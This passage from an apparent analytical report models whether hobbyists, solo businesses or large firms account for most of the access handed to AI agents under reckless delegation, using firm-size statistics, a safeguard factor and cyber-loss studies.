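| Recklessness rate (*r*) | 40% | 10% |
| Reckless delegators (*N·a·r*) | 20,000 | 600 |
| Units each one exposes (*w*) | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total access handed over (*N·a·r·w*) | 20,000 | 6,000,000 |

Hobbyists who use agents are four times as likely as large firms to be reckless, and they make up 97% of reckless delegators. But they account for only 0.3% of the access that reckless delegators hand over. The claims about rate and number are therefore true here, but the claim that hobbyists hand over most of the access is false. Even if every hobbyist with an agent were reckless, their share would be below 1%.

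There are about 33 reckless hobbyists for each reckless large firm (20,000 ÷ 600). The firms therefore account for most of the two groups' combined exposure if each exposes more than about 33 times as much as a hobbyist.

### Real firm sizes

Official statistics can replace the invented sizes. Britain had 8,335 businesses with at least 250 employees at the start of 2025 (Department for Business and Trade, *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025*, 2025) and 8,355 a year later (Ingham, *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop*, 2026). The European figures below come from *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (Cyprus Mail, 2025), and the American ones from *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026), which counts a firm as large if it has at least 500 employees.

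| | Large firms | Share of all businesses | Share of jobs | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | 8,335 | 0.15% | 40% | 49% |
| EU, 2024 | 55,000 | 0.2% | 36% | 51% |
| US, 2022 | 21,041 | 0.06% | 54% | 65% |

Revenue is a crude measure of what an agent could reach. A small clinic, for example, may hold more sensitive data than a wholesaler with much higher sales. But large firms also lead on value added, which excludes the cost of what firms buy from others. Eurostat (2025) figures for 2023 imply that they produced about 49% of it.

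Nobody keeps a register of hobbyists, so the closest official group is businesses without employees, most of them one person working alone. Britain had 4.27 million of these solo businesses in 2025, with an average turnover of about £94,000. The average large firm had a turnover of £323 million, about 3,400 times as much. In the United States, solo businesses numbered 30.4 million in 2023 and brought in nearly $1.8 trillion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026). That is about $59,000 each, while the average large American firm brought in about $1.6 billion, some 27,000 times as much. The invented figure of 10,000 lies between these two ratios.

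The next table uses these real sizes but keeps the invented adoption and recklessness rates. It treats revenue as the resources exposed.

| | Reckless solo businesses | Reckless large firms | Revenue exposed by solo businesses | Revenue exposed by large firms | Large firms' share of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 85,000 | 500 | £8 billion | £162 billion | 95% |
| US | 609,000 | 1,260 | $36 billion | $2 trillion | 98% |

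The number of firms in a group multiplied by their average revenue is the group's total revenue, so the result depends on each group's share of the economy. Large British firms take 6.7 times as much revenue as all solo businesses combined. They will therefore account for more of the recklessly delegated access unless the share of solo businesses that delegate recklessly (*a·r*) is more than 6.7 times the share of large firms that do. In the United States, it would have to be about 18 times as high.

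The invented adoption rate of 5% may be too low for solo businesses. If agent use matched the Office for National Statistics' figures for AI use (28% of the smallest businesses and 49% of the largest) and the recklessness rates stayed at 40% and 10%, large British firms' share of the access would fall from 95% to 75%.

The definition of "small" matters more. British businesses with fewer than 50 employees, including those run by one person working alone, take in £1.9 trillion a year, compared with £2.7 trillion for large firms. If 28% of these small businesses used agents and 40% of those users were reckless, they would account for 61% of the access handed over recklessly, excluding medium-sized firms. The access claim would then be true of small businesses in general, although it was false of people working alone. At these adoption rates, small businesses account for the larger share if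 their users are more than about 2.5 times as likely to be reckless as large firms' users.

### What one agent can reach

These calculations assume that a reckless firm exposes everything it has, but most agents have access to far less. An agent that answers questions from a retailer's customers may be able to see recent orders but not have access to the payroll or the warehouses.

The calculations in the following table assume that a large firm's agent can reach 1% of the firm's resources, and then 0.1%. They still assume that a hobbyist's or solo business's agent can reach everything its principal has.

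| Share of a large firm's resources exposed | Large firms' share of access: invented example | With UK sizes | With US sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 95% | 98% |
| 1% | 75% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Break-even point | 0.33% | 5% | 1.8% |

At 1%, large firms still hold most of the access in the invented example, but they don't with either country's real firm sizes. At 0.1%, small principals hold most of it in every version. The access claim could therefore be true if large firms confine each agent to a small part of their systems.

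The higher shares are more plausible than they look, for two reasons. First, the calculation counts a firm once, however many agents it has. If a British firm had five badly controlled agents that each reached a different 1% of its resources, it would be at the break-even point of about 5%. Second, each share is an average, so a few extreme cases can raise it. If one reckless firm in 20 gave an agent access to all its resources and the other 19 exposed almost nothing, the average would also be about 5%.

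Solo businesses may also expose only part of what they own. If their agents reached only half of it, large firms would need to expose only half as much to match the solo businesses' total.

None of the surveys of agent permissions measured what share of a firm's resources its agents could access. The accident at Amazon and the near-accidents at Anthropic do not settle the question either.

### Safeguards as a discount on harm

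Even if large firms hand over more access, they may suffer less harm from it, because they have backups, monitoring and staff who can step in. In Britain, according to DSIT, 76% of large businesses have a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses, and 85% have a business continuity plan that covers cyber security, compared with 29% of micro businesses. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports that 84% of firms with at least 250 employees have a security monitoring system, compared with 34% of those with 10 to 49. In *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), Allianz Commercial credits large insured companies' preparation and response with limiting some of that year's big losses.

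These safeguards enter the formula as a harm-reduction factor, *k*. If each reckless delegator is equally likely to have an accident, the expected harm from a group is proportional to

*N·a·r·w* ÷ *k*

For small principals, *k* is set at 1. If large firms' safeguards reduce the loss to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, their *k* is 10. Small principals cause more of the harm only if large firms' *k* is greater than their access divided by small principals' access.

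In the invented example that ratio is 300, so the safeguards would have to prevent more than 99.7% of the harm. With real sizes, *k* would have to exceed 20 in Britain, which means preventing about 95% of the harm, and 55 in the United States, which means preventing about 98%.

But limited reach and good safeguards work together. If agents at large British firms reach a fifth of the firms' resources, a *k* of 4 is enough to make the two groups equal. In the invented example with a reach of 1%, *k* only needs to exceed 3.

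A good backup could easily provide a *k* of 20 against accidental deletion, but it would do nothing about a leak, because data that strangers have copied can't be made secret again. Including full backups in *k* would also count the same safeguard twice, since a firm whose backups would restore everything is not delegating recklessly and is already outside the 10%. For firms inside the 10%, *k* can include only partial protection, such as noticing a leak sooner, so it is probably much lower than for large firms in general.

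### What ordinary cyber losses suggest

No one has measured *k* for agents, but records of other cyber incidents show how quickly losses grow with firm size. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analysed publicly reported incidents, most of them attacks. The median loss was $357,000 for firms with annual revenue below $100 million and $2.2 million for those above $10 billion. The larger firms had at least 100 times the revenue, but their median loss was about six times as large, so they lost at most one-sixteenth as much per dollar of revenue.

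That gap reflects both limited reach and good safeguards, and for a typical incident it could be enough to reverse the British result. Large firms have less of an advantage in severe incidents. At the 95th percentile, losses were $9.1 million for small firms and $266 million for large ones, a ratio of 29, so large firms' loss per dollar may have been only about 3.4 times lower. Severe incidents also account for most of the total loss. Across all firms, the mean loss was $14 million, 23 times the median.

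Large firms also have more incidents. The Cyentia Institute recorded over 1,000 times as many per company at firms with revenue above $100 billion as at those below $10 million. Disclosure rules and press attention explain some of this. But a reckless large firm with many agents will probably have more accidents than a reckless hobbyist, and a *k* based on the cost of one incident leaves that out.

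Firms with revenue just under $100 million have far more resources than hobbyists. Claims Journal (2020) reported an earlier Cyentia estimate that a business with annual revenue under $100,000 would probably lose a quarter of its annual earnings in a breach. For a company with revenue above $10 billion, a $2.2 million loss is at most 0.022% of revenue. This suggests a far larger proportional advantage for big firms, though a tiny firm's breach may enter the public record only if it is unusually serious.

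DSIT instead surveyed a random sample of about 2,000 businesses, so its data include minor incidents that never become public. The costliest 5% of cases cost at least about £4,000 each for micro and small businesses and £10,000 for medium and large ones, so cost again rose much more slowly than business size. However, most of these incidents were fraudulent emails, and a sample of this size will miss most of the rare disasters.

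In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of insurance claims by large companies reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of claims by companies with revenue below $2 billion. But the smaller companies made nearly all the claims, so they made 66 claims of that size, compared with 56 by the large ones. Because the smaller companies averaged $108 million in revenue, these figures are better evidence about medium-sized firms than about people working alone.

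Medium-sized firms also make it hard to use a single *k* for everyone below the top. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) compared firms' size with security scores from the risk-modelling company CyberCube. The largest firms scored best, those with revenue of $1 million to $10 million scored worst, and very small firms scored fairly well, partly because attackers have little to gain from them. That doesn't protect very small firms from their own agents' mistakes, so they may be less prepared for an agent accident than their scores suggest.

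### When the damage falls on other people

A principal's own revenue can greatly understate the harm its agent might do, as it did for PocketOS and would for a contractor with administrator rights at client firms.

A small number of such contractors would change the result. In the British calculation, about 85,000 solo businesses delegate recklessly. If 475 of them, or one in 180, each had full access to one average large firm, solo businesses would hold as much access as the reckless large firms do, even if those firms exposed everything. With a dozen clients of that size each, 40 contractors would be enough.

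Access of this kind has contributed to many of the worst cyber incidents. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The study advises firms to check what access and data each partner has, as well as whether the partner is secure.

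But large firms also hold other people's data, often far more of it. A cloud provider can reach the systems of thousands of customers, and a payroll company has the bank details of other firms' staff. Counting harm to outsiders therefore raises *w* for both groups. It favours the access claim only if small principals have more access to other people's systems, relative to their own revenue, than large firms do.
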